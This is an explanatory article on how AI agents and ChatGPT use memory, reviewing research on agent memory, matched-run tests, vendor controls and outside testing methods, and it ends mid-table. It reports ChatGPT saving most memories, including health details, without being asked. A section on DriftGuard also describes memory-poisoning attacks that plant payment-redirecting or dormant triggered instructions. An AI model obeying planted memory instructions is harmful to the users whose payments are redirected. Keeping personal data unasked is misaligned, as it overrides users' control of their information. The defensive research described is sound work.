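Agents that learn from their own work usually keep two kinds of memory. Raw records are step-by-step accounts of earlier tasks, and condensed lessons are short pieces of advice drawn from them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents use what these memories contain. They covered four memory systems, 13 models and nine sets of tasks, and changed the memories in several ways:

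- They emptied the memory but kept its heading.
- They shuffled the steps of raw records.
- They replaced records or lessons with unrelated ones.
- They damaged parts of the lessons, or replaced them with meaningless symbols.

One of the systems, G-Memory, has several agents share both kinds of memory. These are its results on the household tasks of ALFWorld, with the model Qwen3-235B:

| Change | Tasks completed |
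|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| Raw examples collected beforehand replaced with unrelated ones | 47.8% |
| The agents' own raw records emptied | 71.6% |
| Lessons replaced with meaningless symbols | 77.6% |

The agents succeeded on 41 fewer of the 134 test tasks with the unrelated examples, and on one fewer with the meaningless symbols. Emptying the agents' own records led to nine fewer successes, which could be chance. With GPT-5.2, shuffling those records had a much larger effect, lowering the success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%. The pattern was similar in the other systems and with stronger models, except on knowledge questions, where neither kind of memory made much difference.

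In ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks. But when the lessons were replaced with unrelated advice or meaningless symbols, the agent did about as well, and sometimes slightly better. Comparing runs with and without the lessons would therefore have shown an influence, though the advice itself apparently contributed very little. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of a block of text, or its style, may explain the gain.

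The comparison isn't entirely fair to lessons. An unrelated raw record shows the agent a sequence of wrong actions, which may mislead it, while the unrelated lessons were harmless remarks, such as "literature has various genres." The damaged lessons also remained mostly readable, with a few words replaced by error markers, so the agent may still have understood the advice. Most of the lessons were also general, such as advice to refine a search that keeps returning the wrong results. "Ruth is allergic to peanuts" is also condensed from a conversation, but it is specific and easy to act on. The results are a good reason to test summaries, but not to assume that agents ignore all of them.

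Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. Many lessons are too vague to guide an action, the model gives more weight to the current task than to the lessons, and some tasks require no knowledge beyond what the model already has. They also looked at cases where an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them. With Qwen3-32B on shopping tasks, 79% of these failures came from lessons that distracted the agent from the goal. In other cases, agents relied on outdated assumptions about a website or drew conclusions without enough evidence.

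In one example, a user asked what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. One lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent followed it and reported $2,126.32. Without the lessons, it opened the details of a cancelled order and reported $365.42. A language model graded both answers, failing the first and passing the second. The lesson clearly changed the agent's behaviour, but another example in the paper dates the $365.42 order to May 2023, so the passing answer was about the wrong order. Recorded actions are therefore safer evidence of influence than grades, which can be wrong.

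### Agents that repeat earlier outputs

Raw records strongly influence agents partly because agents imitate them. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this experience-following, meaning that an agent tends to produce a similar output when a new task closely resembles one in memory. They studied an agent that writes code to query health records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on a network. Each agent recalled one to four earlier tasks with their outputs and used them as examples.

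Similar outputs alone don't prove that memory caused them, since similar tasks often have similar answers. The better evidence comes from giving the same agent different rules for what to store. All versions started with the same memory, and these are their success rates:

| What the agent added | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
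| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only correct outputs | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new. They copied earlier mistakes, saved the results and then copied those. The last row is a best case, because Xiong and colleagues checked the outputs against known answers, which an operator usually doesn't have. Some correct records were also poor examples, because the old and new tasks looked alike but needed different answers.

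Suppose Ruth's assistant planned a satay dinner for her colleagues in June, when she was away. If it saved that menu as a successful example, it may copy the satay when she makes a very similar request in September, even though the model also read the allergy entry. A tester who varied only the allergy entry might conclude that it has little influence, when the old menu outweighed it. So it's worth testing an entry both on requests that closely resemble earlier tasks and on new ones.

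### Influence and quality are separate

A difference of 47.5 points shows that the delivery entry affects the choice, but not that supplier A is the right choice. The entry could be out of date. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, measured influence on individual decisions before asking whether it was good. After an agent finished a task, they had it draw lessons from important steps. They then returned to each step and compared the probabilities of the available actions with the lesson, $P_1$, and without it, $P_0$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

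$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, \bar P) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, \bar P), \qquad \bar P = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_1 + P_0)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. $D$ runs from 0 bits, when the lesson changes nothing, to 1 bit. If the purchasing agent has only two suppliers to choose from, the delivery entry scores 0.17 bits and the invoice entry 0.0006 bits.

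Most of the 2,785 lessons that Yin and colleagues tested scored close to zero. Of the others, some made a good action more likely and some made one less likely, and the same was true of bad actions. The test covered only the verb of each action, so it would have missed a lesson that changed which object the agent picked up. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide.

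*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) uses matched runs to choose which memory entries the model should read. For each candidate, the model answers without memory, with only that entry, and with an altered version of it. The system keeps the entry if it improves the score and the altered version doesn't score higher. The benchmark, Causal-LoCoMo, has 87 questions based on LoCoMo conversations, with 89 useful entries, 348 irrelevant ones and 54 plausible but false ones. On average, a useful entry raised the score by 0.307 on a scale from 0 to 1, an irrelevant one lowered it by 0.009, and a false one lowered it by 0.033.

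Choosing entries this way gave a final score of 0.846, compared with 0.839 for ordinary vector search and 0.429 without memory. The lead over vector search amounts to 71 correct answers instead of 68. The two methods differed more in how many of the 54 false entries they selected, with none for the new method and 53 for vector search. But the system used the benchmark's own labels to screen out harmful entries and the known answers to calculate the scores. Srivastava acknowledges that a real agent would have to predict the labels. Nobody knows the right answer to Ruth's request in advance, either. Testing each entry alone also misses any that help only in combination.

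Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *ConMem*, judge influence and quality separately when deciding whether to store a new entry. One of their examples is a user who asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, after which the assistant stores that the user is vegetarian. ConMem tries to catch such mistakes as follows:

1. A model writes three future requests. The entry should help with one, make no difference to another, and be easy to misuse in the third, for example because the request is about someone else.
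2. The model answers each request with and without the entry.
3. A judge that can't see the entry picks the better answer from each pair.
4. An auditor that can see it decides whether the entry changed the answer, and whether the change was useful, unnecessary or risky.
5. The system averages the points below. It stores the entry if the average is positive and rejects it if negative. If the average is zero, another model call decides.

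| Request | Useful change | Unnecessary change | Risky change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry should help | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Entry should make no difference | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Entry is easy to misuse | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

A useful change earns points only if the judge also prefers the answer with the entry.

Suppose recalling Ruth's peanut allergy improves a dinner menu (+1.0) and doesn't affect a spreadsheet (0). The third request is a lunch for a team that doesn't include her, and the assistant leaves out peanuts anyway. If the auditor labels this unnecessary, the average is 0.17 and ConMem stores the allergy, but if it labels this risky, the average is −0.17 and ConMem never stores it. Because the outcome depends on one label from one model, an operator may want to exempt allergies from this test.

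The benchmark has 1,079 possible memories, and users decided which ones should be stored. ConMem made the right decision for 75.2% of them, only slightly better than the 72.2% it would get by storing everything. It rejected 39% of the memories users didn't want stored and 11% of those they did. MemoryBank's scoring method, which Zhang and colleagues adapted for comparison, had lower overall accuracy but did better when wanted and unwanted memories counted equally, with 68.0% against ConMem's 64.2%. ConMem also needs at least 14 model calls per entry.

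The strongest argument for separating the two judgments is that accuracy fell to 55.1% without the auditor, because the system then attributed every difference between two answers to the entry. The system answers each request only once in each condition, so it needs the auditor to identify differences that the entry didn't cause. Repeated runs would measure this variation directly but would take more compute.

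### Entries that recall never selects

All of these tests start with an entry that reaches the model. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, point out that ordinary logs reveal nothing about the effect of the others. For a given request, they split the usefulness of a memory $m$ into two factors:

$$U(m) = P(m \in R) \times U_R(m)$$

$P(m \in R)$ is the probability that recall selects the memory, and $U_R(m)$ is how much the memory improves the result once the model reads it. If the probability is zero, the product is zero however useful the memory would have been. Removing such a memory from the store doesn't test its usefulness, because the model reads the same text either way.

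Suppose the entry for Ruth's peanut allergy ranks ninth for dinner requests and the model reads only the top two. Deleting the entry leaves every menu unchanged, so a program that removes useless entries might delete it, even though it would have kept peanuts off the menu if the model had read it.

Recall never selected 54% of the entries needed to answer questions in LongMemEval, 67% in LoCoMo, and 28% in Mem0. Reading more entries is an inefficient remedy, since reaching half of the missed ones in Mem0 meant giving the model 138 of about 291 entries.

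Behnam and Wang reserve some of the places in the prompt for entries chosen at random. In their default setup, the model reads six entries. If two of the places are random, 90 requests provide 180 random places for a pool of 32 entries, so each entry gets five or six. The system assigns these places evenly because independent random draws would leave about a third of the entries with fewer than five. An entry's estimated effect is the average result when it had a random place minus the average result when it didn't.

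The score was how often a needed entry received a higher estimate than an unneeded one, so guessing would score 50%. Removing entries from the store at random scored 54%, while giving entries places in the prompt at random scored 66%. The two methods did equally well on entries that recall already selected reliably, so the improvement came from entries the model would otherwise never have read. When the system used these estimates to free up space, 5.2 of every 100 entries it deleted were needed, instead of 10.9.

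Five turns per entry can reveal only very large effects, because the 95% interval for a yes-or-no outcome can be about 45 points either way. Even five turns for every entry in a store of 588, the average for LoCoMo, would take 1,470 requests with two random places each. Behnam and Wang tested a much smaller pool and made sure it contained the needed entries. Three practical ways of choosing the pool found almost none of those entries.

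Random entries can also make replies worse, especially if they push out useful ones. For something like an allergy, an operator should run the experiment on saved requests, or add extra places for random entries rather than taking places from normal recall. To investigate a single missed entry, it's simpler to put it in the prompt by hand and compare the results with and without it.

The estimates also depend on the request. When Behnam and Wang estimated an entry's effect on one LoCoMo question, needed entries scored higher 78% of the time. This fell to 58% when they averaged over all questions, because most of the needed entries mattered for only one question in 30. None of their methods for combining past effects predicted well what an entry would contribute to new questions. Testing an entry on one kind of request can therefore explain the agent's response to that kind of request, but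 it's a poor basis for deciding whether to delete the entry.

### Estimating influence while the agent runs

Matched runs usually come too late to prevent harm, and running them before every action would make an agent very slow. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems by doing the runs in advance and training a model to predict their results. They want to catch memory entries that mislead the agent, such as a planted instruction to send payments to an attacker.

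Each training example comes from returning to the moment before an action and continuing the task twice, with the same settings and tool state. One continuation uses the original memory entries. In the other, a language model has removed any suspicious instruction from one entry and kept its harmless facts. Comparing the two shows whether the edit changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or rescued a failed task. Each label is the majority result of three repetitions.

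A model with seven billion parameters then learns to predict these labels from the request, the entries and what the agent has done so far. While the agent runs, the model scores each recalled entry before the next action. If any of the four predicted risks is too high, a larger model rewrites the entry.

This adds 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens per task and is about 20 times faster than replaying the task for each entry. The rewriting takes roughly 80% of the added time. These are the detection results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, on three benchmarks of attacks on memory:

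| | MINJA | AgentPoison | MPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision averaged over thresholds, DriftGuard | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Same, Claude Opus 5 with examples | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Same, random guessing | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Chance of ranking a harmful entry above a harmless one | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Harmful entries caught when 10% of harmless ones are flagged | 67% | 73% | 55% |

Harmful entries are rare, so the result in the last row is less impressive than it looks. In MPBench, about 41 of every 1,000 recalled entries are harmful. DriftGuard would catch 23 of them but also flag 96 harmless ones, so about four out of five warnings would be false. Since DriftGuard rewrites entries instead of deleting them, a false warning may do little damage. But rewriting almost every entry made the agents much worse at their tasks.

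DriftGuard works well as a defence in these tests. In the hardest one, attackers planted instructions that stayed inactive until a certain subject came up. Compared with no defence, DriftGuard reduced the attack success rate from 77.4% to 3.3% and raised task success from 11.5% to 56.1%.

It's less useful as a general measure of influence. Ruth's allergy entry contains no suspicious instruction, so the rewriting step should leave it alone and the comparison would show no change, even if the entry determines the whole menu. A low score therefore means an entry is probably harmless, but it doesn't show whether the agent used it. Pan and colleagues also changed only one entry at a time, so the training data don't include attacks that split an instruction across several entries. After an incident, investigators can use the scores to help choose which entries to examine first, but they still have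 to do the matched runs.

### What remains unseen after a good test

Even 600 runs per condition wouldn't explain why the delivery entry affects the agent's choice. The model may be responding to the information about supplier A's reliability, or simply to A's name appearing in the prompt. The model's own account of its reasons can't settle the question, but more tests can narrow it down. If the agent still tends to choose A when the entry says that A delivered late, the name probably matters more than the claim.

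Researchers with access to a model's weights can also estimate how strongly each part of the prompt affects the output. Zhao and colleagues found that, in the Qwen3 models, condensed lessons had consistently little effect, while the current task dominated the later layers. These estimates agree with their other tests, but they don't show the agent's reason for acting in the ordinary sense.

A matched test also can't show why the agent chose A in 12 runs without the delivery entry. The cause could be other entries, the wording of the request or something the model learned in training. Removing all the memory would separate the effect of other entries from the other two causes. A preference from training would still be present in both conditions, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out. Such a preference can also hide an entry's importance. If a model already avoids peanuts in dinner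 menus for groups, Ruth's allergy entry will show almost no influence. That habit may disappear after a change of model and the same entry may become essential, so the operator has to repeat the test.

Effects that build up over many sessions are the hardest to detect. The health-records agents tested by Xiong and colleagues all started with the same 100 records, so a test on the first day would have found no difference between them. After more than 2,000 tasks, the agent that stored everything was right 13% of the time, compared with 39% for the one that stored only correct outputs.

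To look for such effects, an operator can make two copies of the store, remove the entry from one, and give an agent using each copy the same long series of simulated requests. Each pair of copies counts as only one observation, because every session depends on the ones before it. Forty pairs with 60 sessions per copy would need 4,800 sessions.

Testing a memory entry long after the agent first recalled it can miss the entry's influence. Suppose an entry about delivery led the agent to choose supplier A in March, and the agent saved a note after each successful order. By September there are 20 notes in A's favour. Removing the original entry no longer changes the agent's choice, although that entry may be the reason the 20 notes exist.

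## Examining memory in a large deployed assistant

An operator can remove the delivery entry from the store and repeat the order 40 times. A ChatGPT user can't run that test, because OpenAI keeps the store and shows only part of it. An outsider can still learn quite a lot from OpenAI's documentation, data users can request, and careful tests with ordinary accounts.

### From a list of notes to a summary

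ChatGPT's first lasting memory, launched in April 2024, was a list of short entries called saved memories. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), OpenAI's personalization lead, Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, compared it to a personalized notebook. The model added entries only during a conversation. Users could read and delete any entry, so the contents were open to inspection even though the model decided internally whether to add an entry.

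In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of dreaming, a background process that draws on the user's chat history. ChatGPT then had two kinds of memory, which OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* still describes. A saved memory stays until the user deletes it, while details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as helpful. Users could read their saved memories in full, but OpenAI didn't add a page summarizing the details from past chats until 2026.

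OpenAI introduced that page with a new version of dreaming, which it began rolling out on 4 June 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. The new version no longer needs the list, though some users can switch back to it. Users can read, correct and add to a prose profile of their work, hobbies, travel and so on, and can say which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. For more detail, OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT, though an agent's account of its own memory is weak evidence.

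Users can now read at least a summary of what the background process has produced, so the memory is more open than it was in 2025. It is still less open than in 2024, because the summary only describes the memory, whereas the list was the memory itself.

### The case for replacing the list

In its launch post, OpenAI says it built the new system because memories went stale and were sometimes wrong, and because memory had to work for hundreds of millions of users over several years. In one example, a user who has returned home to California from Singapore asks for takeout that is still open. With a stale memory, ChatGPT says it is 5:19 a.m. in Singapore and recommends a 24-hour McDonald's there. With an updated memory, it suggests restaurants near the user's home. The user could have found the mistake in the old list, but only by opening the settings before ordering.

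The list also omitted anything nobody thought to save. Dreaming was too expensive to offer Free users until OpenAI cut the computing needed to serve them to about a fifth of what it had been.

OpenAI tested three things. The first is whether ChatGPT uses facts it already has, for example by recommending flash equipment that fits the user's underwater camera. The second is whether it follows preferences, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The third is whether it answers correctly when time has passed. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives these results:

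| Test | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Accounting for time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the 2024 list scored 41.5% on facts and 31.4% on preferences, so both scores have roughly doubled in two years. These gains matter more to most users than being able to read every entry.

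The figures are hard to check, though. The text of OpenAI's post describes the gains only in words and leaves out the number of test prompts, who or what graded the answers, and whether the same chat model answered for all three systems. If a newer model answered in 2026, some of the improvement may have come from the model. The comparison also covers only the Plus and Pro versions, so it is weak evidence about the cheaper version for Free users. Ruth's allergy most closely resembles the preference test, which ChatGPT still failed more than a quarter of the time.

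OpenAI's reasons support updating memory automatically, but none requires hiding how the updates happen. OpenClaw and Claude Managed Agents also consolidate memory in the background, and both keep earlier versions that an operator can compare. One argument for showing less is that few people would read a complete record covering years of chats, but a vendor could show the summary and keep the full record one click away. Another is that a published ranking rule might help someone who plants false information in an email that ChatGPT reads.

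### What the controls change

ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's Library and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI says on its help page that the memory summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources it doesn't display individually.

A second view, Sources, may appear below a personalized reply. It can list the past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and emails that contributed, and the user can open them or mark them as relevant or not. OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor behind a reply. ChatGPT may also use what it remembers to word a web search. If Ruth asks for a restaurant and ChatGPT searches for "peanut-free", her peanut allergy has affected the results even if ChatGPT doesn't mention it in the reply.

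The controls sound more alike than they are:

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Mentions in past chats |
| Deletes a chat | The chat goes | Any separate saved memory made from it |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information in the summary goes, and Memory turns off | Past chats |
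| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT can't read the app any more | Chats that already used its content |

"Don't mention this again" therefore demotes a memory, although a user could easily assume it deletes the memory. If a user chooses "Delete and turn off memory" but later turns Memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats.

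To remove Lisbon completely, Ruth has to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, regular and archived chats, Library files and connected apps. She'd probably forget the hotel's confirmation email in Gmail. She also has to wait for the changes to take effect. Even with Memory off, OpenAI may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

### What OpenAI doesn't publish about ranking

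OpenAI says that ChatGPT decides which information is relevant to a reply and looks through a user's history only when this is likely to help. The controls for saved memories can include "automatic prioritization", but the help page gives no rule for it. OpenAI doesn't publish the signals behind the ranking, their weights, any minimum score, or how much a memory's score falls with age. It also doesn't say how often dreaming runs, or whether a detail that disappears from the summary has only dropped in rank. An OpenClaw operator, by contrast, can look up all six weights and the half-life.

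If ChatGPT proposes satay in September, Ruth can't tell which step failed, but she can search her chats for "peanut". If the March conversation is still there, the fact was available and a later step failed. Lack of space probably isn't the cause, since OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference from chat history.

Another possible reason is that ChatGPT was trained not to keep the fact. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT FAQs* says ChatGPT is trained not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Ruth should therefore ask explicitly. OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember. Custom instructions are a good alternative for an allergy, because Ruth writes the text herself and keeping it doesn't depend on dreaming.

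The 2026 memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated work. OpenAI's agreement on US health data doesn't cover this memory, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter protected health information while using it.

### What researchers found in saved memories

The best outside evidence about ChatGPT's memory comes from users' own data. Under the right of access in the EU's GDPR, people can get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu et al., 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data and donated it for research. The participants came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, and each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use.

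When ChatGPT saved a memory, it called an internal tool named "bio", and the exported chats included these calls along with the visible messages. The researchers searched for the tool's confirmation messages, then traced each one back to the text ChatGPT had saved and the user message just before it. This gave them 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people, each with the message that triggered it. In conversations with at least one entry, ChatGPT saved something after about one message in 11.

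A data request can thus recover a partial history of writes that the settings page doesn't show, but not which entries ChatGPT later read. The 2,050 entries are a record of writes over time, so they don't show what any user's memory contained on a particular day.

#### Who decided to save

Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the researchers detected a request, such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT saved the other 96% without such a request. This fits poorly with the common description of the old system as a list of things users asked it to save. OpenAI's account, that the system relied on strong cues, is consistent with the finding only if many of those cues weren't requests.

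The true share of requests may be somewhat higher than 4%, because the trigger terms that Dash and colleagues list are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the search missed two out of three requests, ChatGPT would still have started nearly nine out of ten memory writes.

#### Personal and psychological content

GPT-4o classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing data in the special categories that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as health. Two of the researchers checked 100 English entries. They agreed with each other in 88% of cases but with GPT-4o in only 74% on average, so the 28% and 7% figures are rough.

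GPT-4o evidently applied a narrower test than the GDPR's definition, which would include nearly everything in an account with Ruth's name on it. It mostly picked out names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity, so an operator shouldn't conclude from the 28% figure that the other 72% fall outside the GDPR.

Health appeared in 61% of the special-category entries, or about 88, and about a third of participants had health information in memory. Those 88 entries outnumber all 84 detected requests, many of which presumably concerned other things, so ChatGPT very probably saved health details that nobody had asked it to keep. OpenAI's statement about sensitive data is therefore best read as a description of what it trains for.

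The study found that 52% of entries contained psychological content, which may be its most quoted figure. Some clearly did, such as one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. But the largest category, with 73% of these entries, was "desires", which includes ordinary preferences such as Ruth's liking for short replies. People agreed well with GPT-4o on these labels, so the issue is how broad the category is. As Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* points out, the study doesn't show that ChatGPT keeps a hidden, constantly updated psychological assessment of every user.

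#### Whether the entries were true to the chats

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the entries are grounded in what users said, but the figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's full history, including memories ChatGPT wrote earlier. The share is 47% when entries are compared only with the message that triggered them.

Word overlap is a poor test of whether a memory entry is true. Suppose Ruth writes "I'm allergic to peanuts" and ChatGPT saves "User is allergic to peanuts". Three of the entry's five words appear in her message, so an accurate entry scores 60%. If ChatGPT instead saves "User is not allergic to peanuts" and the entry is compared with a long chat history, every word will appear somewhere, so the false entry scores 100%.

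A better measure comes from asking GPT-4o whether each entry follows from the history:

| GPT-4o's judgement | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

On a sample of 50 entries, the researchers agreed with these ratings about 94% of the time. Some entries in the last group may be accurate, because users had uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. In one weakly supported entry, ChatGPT saved that a user likes Nirvana after the user asked for similar bands. That's probably right, but it is a guess. Axios describes a similar case, in which a reporter once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils and ChatGPT has since remembered a general dislike of them. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, though the 5% gives some idea for saved memories.

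Tom's Guide argues that such inferences are harder to catch than wrong facts. A user who is incorrectly listed as "allergic to peanuts" will fix the entry, but may not notice that "prefers cheap restaurants" is based on one request made the week before payday.

#### Imitating the rule

The rule for writing memories was hidden, so Dash and colleagues trained open models on about 87 examples from five users to imitate its results. The best model's entries had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 to ChatGPT's, and the same model scored 0.68 with just ten examples in its prompt. An auditor could use such a model to guess what ChatGPT would write about a message, but not whether it would write anything, because the comparison used only messages that had produced an entry.

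The researchers also used these models to reword messages so that they reveal less. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test with 36 messages, most rewordings got answers similar to those for the original messages. Users can also reword messages themselves when they don't want a topic remembered.

#### Why the results don't carry over to the 2026 system

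All of this concerns saved memories. Dreaming works in the background, so it presumably leaves no "bio" call in a conversation, and the same search would miss it. It also combines many chats, which makes it harder to trace a statement to one message. The synthesized profile is still personal data, and a user can ask for it. Researchers could start by asking a few volunteers to request their data and check whether the export contains anything missing from their summary page.

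### Other consumer assistants

Anthropic's Claude app has the health-topics setting described in the gluten example. If the setting were off, Ruth would have a documented reason why an allergy was missing from the app's memory. A tester could check the setting by mentioning an invented condition with it on and then with it off. ChatGPT's policy is harder to test because it describes a tendency the model learned in training, and a single saved health detail doesn't disprove a tendency.

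Ohrimenko's cases of deleted facts that came back are a useful warning for users of Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Any of these assistants may still use a chat after the user deletes the memory entry that came from it.

### Testing from outside

An outsider has four main methods:

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Data request | Stored text, sometimes with its trigger | The ranking, or anything the vendor leaves out |
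| Matched accounts | Whether telling the assistant something changed its later replies | Which entry or summary carried the information |
| Planted facts | Whether a fact survives, and whether deletion works | Why a missing fact is missing |
| Repeated questions | How often the assistant uses a fact | What it will do after the next update |

Planted facts should be harmless and hard to guess, such as a bicycle named Marzipan. A basic test with two accounts goes like this:

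1. Use the same plan, region and memory settings for both accounts, since OpenAI says that features vary with them.
2. Hold the same ordinary conversations in both, and mention the bicycle in only one.
3. Wait at least a week or two, because OpenAI doesn't say how often dreaming runs.
4. Save a dated copy of each summary page.
5. Ask about the bicycle in new temporary chats, both directly ("What's my bicycle called?") and through a task ("Write a label for my bicycle").

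ChatGPT's temporary chats are convenient for testing what it remembers, because they can use existing memories but never create or update any. If a tester asked "Is my bicycle called Marzipan?" in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT might remember the name from the question.

A tester with only one account can compare personalized temporary chats with "Unpersonalized" ones. Unpersonalized chats also leave out custom instructions and plugins, so the tester should clear the instructions and turn off the plugins first. Otherwise, the difference between the chats will include their effects.

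The most informative result is a correct answer about a fact that isn't in the summary, because it shows, without access to OpenAI's systems, that the summary is incomplete for that account. If the fact is in the summary and ChatGPT answers the direct question correctly, but its response to the task doesn't reflect the fact, then the assistant can reach the fact but either didn't look it up or didn't use it, and an outsider can't tell which.

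Results are hardest to interpret when a fact never appears. If ChatGPT does not mention the bicycle in any of 30 chats, it might still mention it in up to about 10% of chats (with 95% confidence), and the fact may remain stored for years. A tester who has deleted the fact should therefore ask about it in several ways before concluding that the deletion worked. Repeated questions to one account also measure only that account's memory, so a tester needs many accounts to find out how often ChatGPT keeps such facts.

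#### Estimating how memories fade

A tester can get some idea of demotion without knowing the formula by planting six different facts, one every two weeks, and asking about all of them on the same day. If the test takes place two weeks after the last fact is planted, the facts are between two and 12 weeks old. Planting one fact and asking about it every month is simpler but less reliable, because in many designs each recall refreshes the memory, and the model may change between tests.

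Some facts are more memorable than others, so the tester should repeat the test in six accounts and rotate the order of the facts, so that each fact has a different age in each account. With ten questions per fact, that makes 360 short chats, or about six hours of typing at a minute each. If ChatGPT recalls the facts in 58 of 60 chats at two weeks and 20 of 60 at 12 weeks, recall is fading. Because the 60 chats at each age come from only six accounts, the test would show a large drop but not the shape of the forgetting curve.

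Test accounts also contain fewer chats than real ones. In an account with 20 chats, the memory system has few other details to recall instead of the bicycle, while a real user may have thousands of chats. Adding ordinary conversations on many subjects makes the test fairer but takes much more work.

A tester can also compare saved memories with the 2026 system by asking the same questions under both in one account, because switching between them doesn't delete the chat history. This would be a modest independent check of OpenAI's reported gains.

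#### When the assistant acts

Such tests are becoming more important because ChatGPT can now act on what it remembers. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, agents that work continuously on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots have become better at remembering how users like to work, and they can buy things once the user approves. The app shows what a dot is working on, which helps a user notice a strange purchase, but the user can't see from this which remembered preference led to it.

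Actions are easier to test than conversation, since a tester can count how often a dot proposes supplier A. The user reviews every purchase, so the tester can reject them all and still count the proposals. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, which let users set preferences for how a dot acts. A rule such as "never order food containing peanuts" is safer than relying on the dot to remember the allergy.

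### When the source list and the operator's log disagree

Companies that use ChatGPT often keep their own logs, such as records of which documents their search system returned. OpenAI's Sources list adds a second record of the same reply. When the feature appeared in May 2026, VentureBeat warned that the two records could conflict and called the result a competing context log.

Suppose the purchasing manager asks ChatGPT to choose a supplier. The company's log shows that its search system returned a current price list at 10:02. Sources shows a chat from March in which the manager praised supplier A, and doesn't mention the price list. Both records may be accurate, since they cover different parts of the process:

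- The company's log covers what passed through the company's systems. The March chat never did.
- Sources covers personal context that OpenAI's product chose to display. A missing item proves little, because OpenAI says the list may be incomplete.
- Neither record shows whether the price list or the chat changed the recommendation.

OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how ChatGPT makes the Sources list. If ordinary code records what it placed in the prompt, the list is a shortened recall log. If the model names its sources afterwards, the list is closer to the diary in OpenClaw's DREAMS.md. VentureBeat treats it as the model's own report.

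VentureBeat advises companies to decide in advance which record to rely on. A sensible rule would be to trust the company's log for documents the company supplied, and to treat an entry in Sources as evidence that a memory was involved, without assuming that a missing entry rules one out. Malcolm Harkins of the security company HiddenLayer told VentureBeat that the feature is "directionally useful but insufficient on its own".

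Employees should also save the Sources list when the reply arrives, because a shared link to the conversation omits it. A manager who forwards the link to an auditor sends the recommendation without its evidence. For decisions that a company will have to explain later, it's simpler to turn Memory off and supply the relevant facts through the company's own system. The company then has only one log to check, apart from OpenAI's limited safety uses.

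### Questions for vendors

Buyers could avoid some of this detective work if vendors documented memory in a standard form. In December 2026 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, published a draft of one, developed with the Canadian research institute Mila. Mozilla's *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable* calls it the Agent Memory System Card and compares it to model cards, the documents that describe a model's purpose and weaknesses. The card doesn't give a system a grade. It collects the evidence in one place and opens with six questions, which OpenAI's public pages answer for ChatGPT only in part:

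| What the card asks | What OpenAI's pages on memory offer |
|---|---|
| What evidence shows that memory improves performance? | Gains on three tests of its own, with examples |
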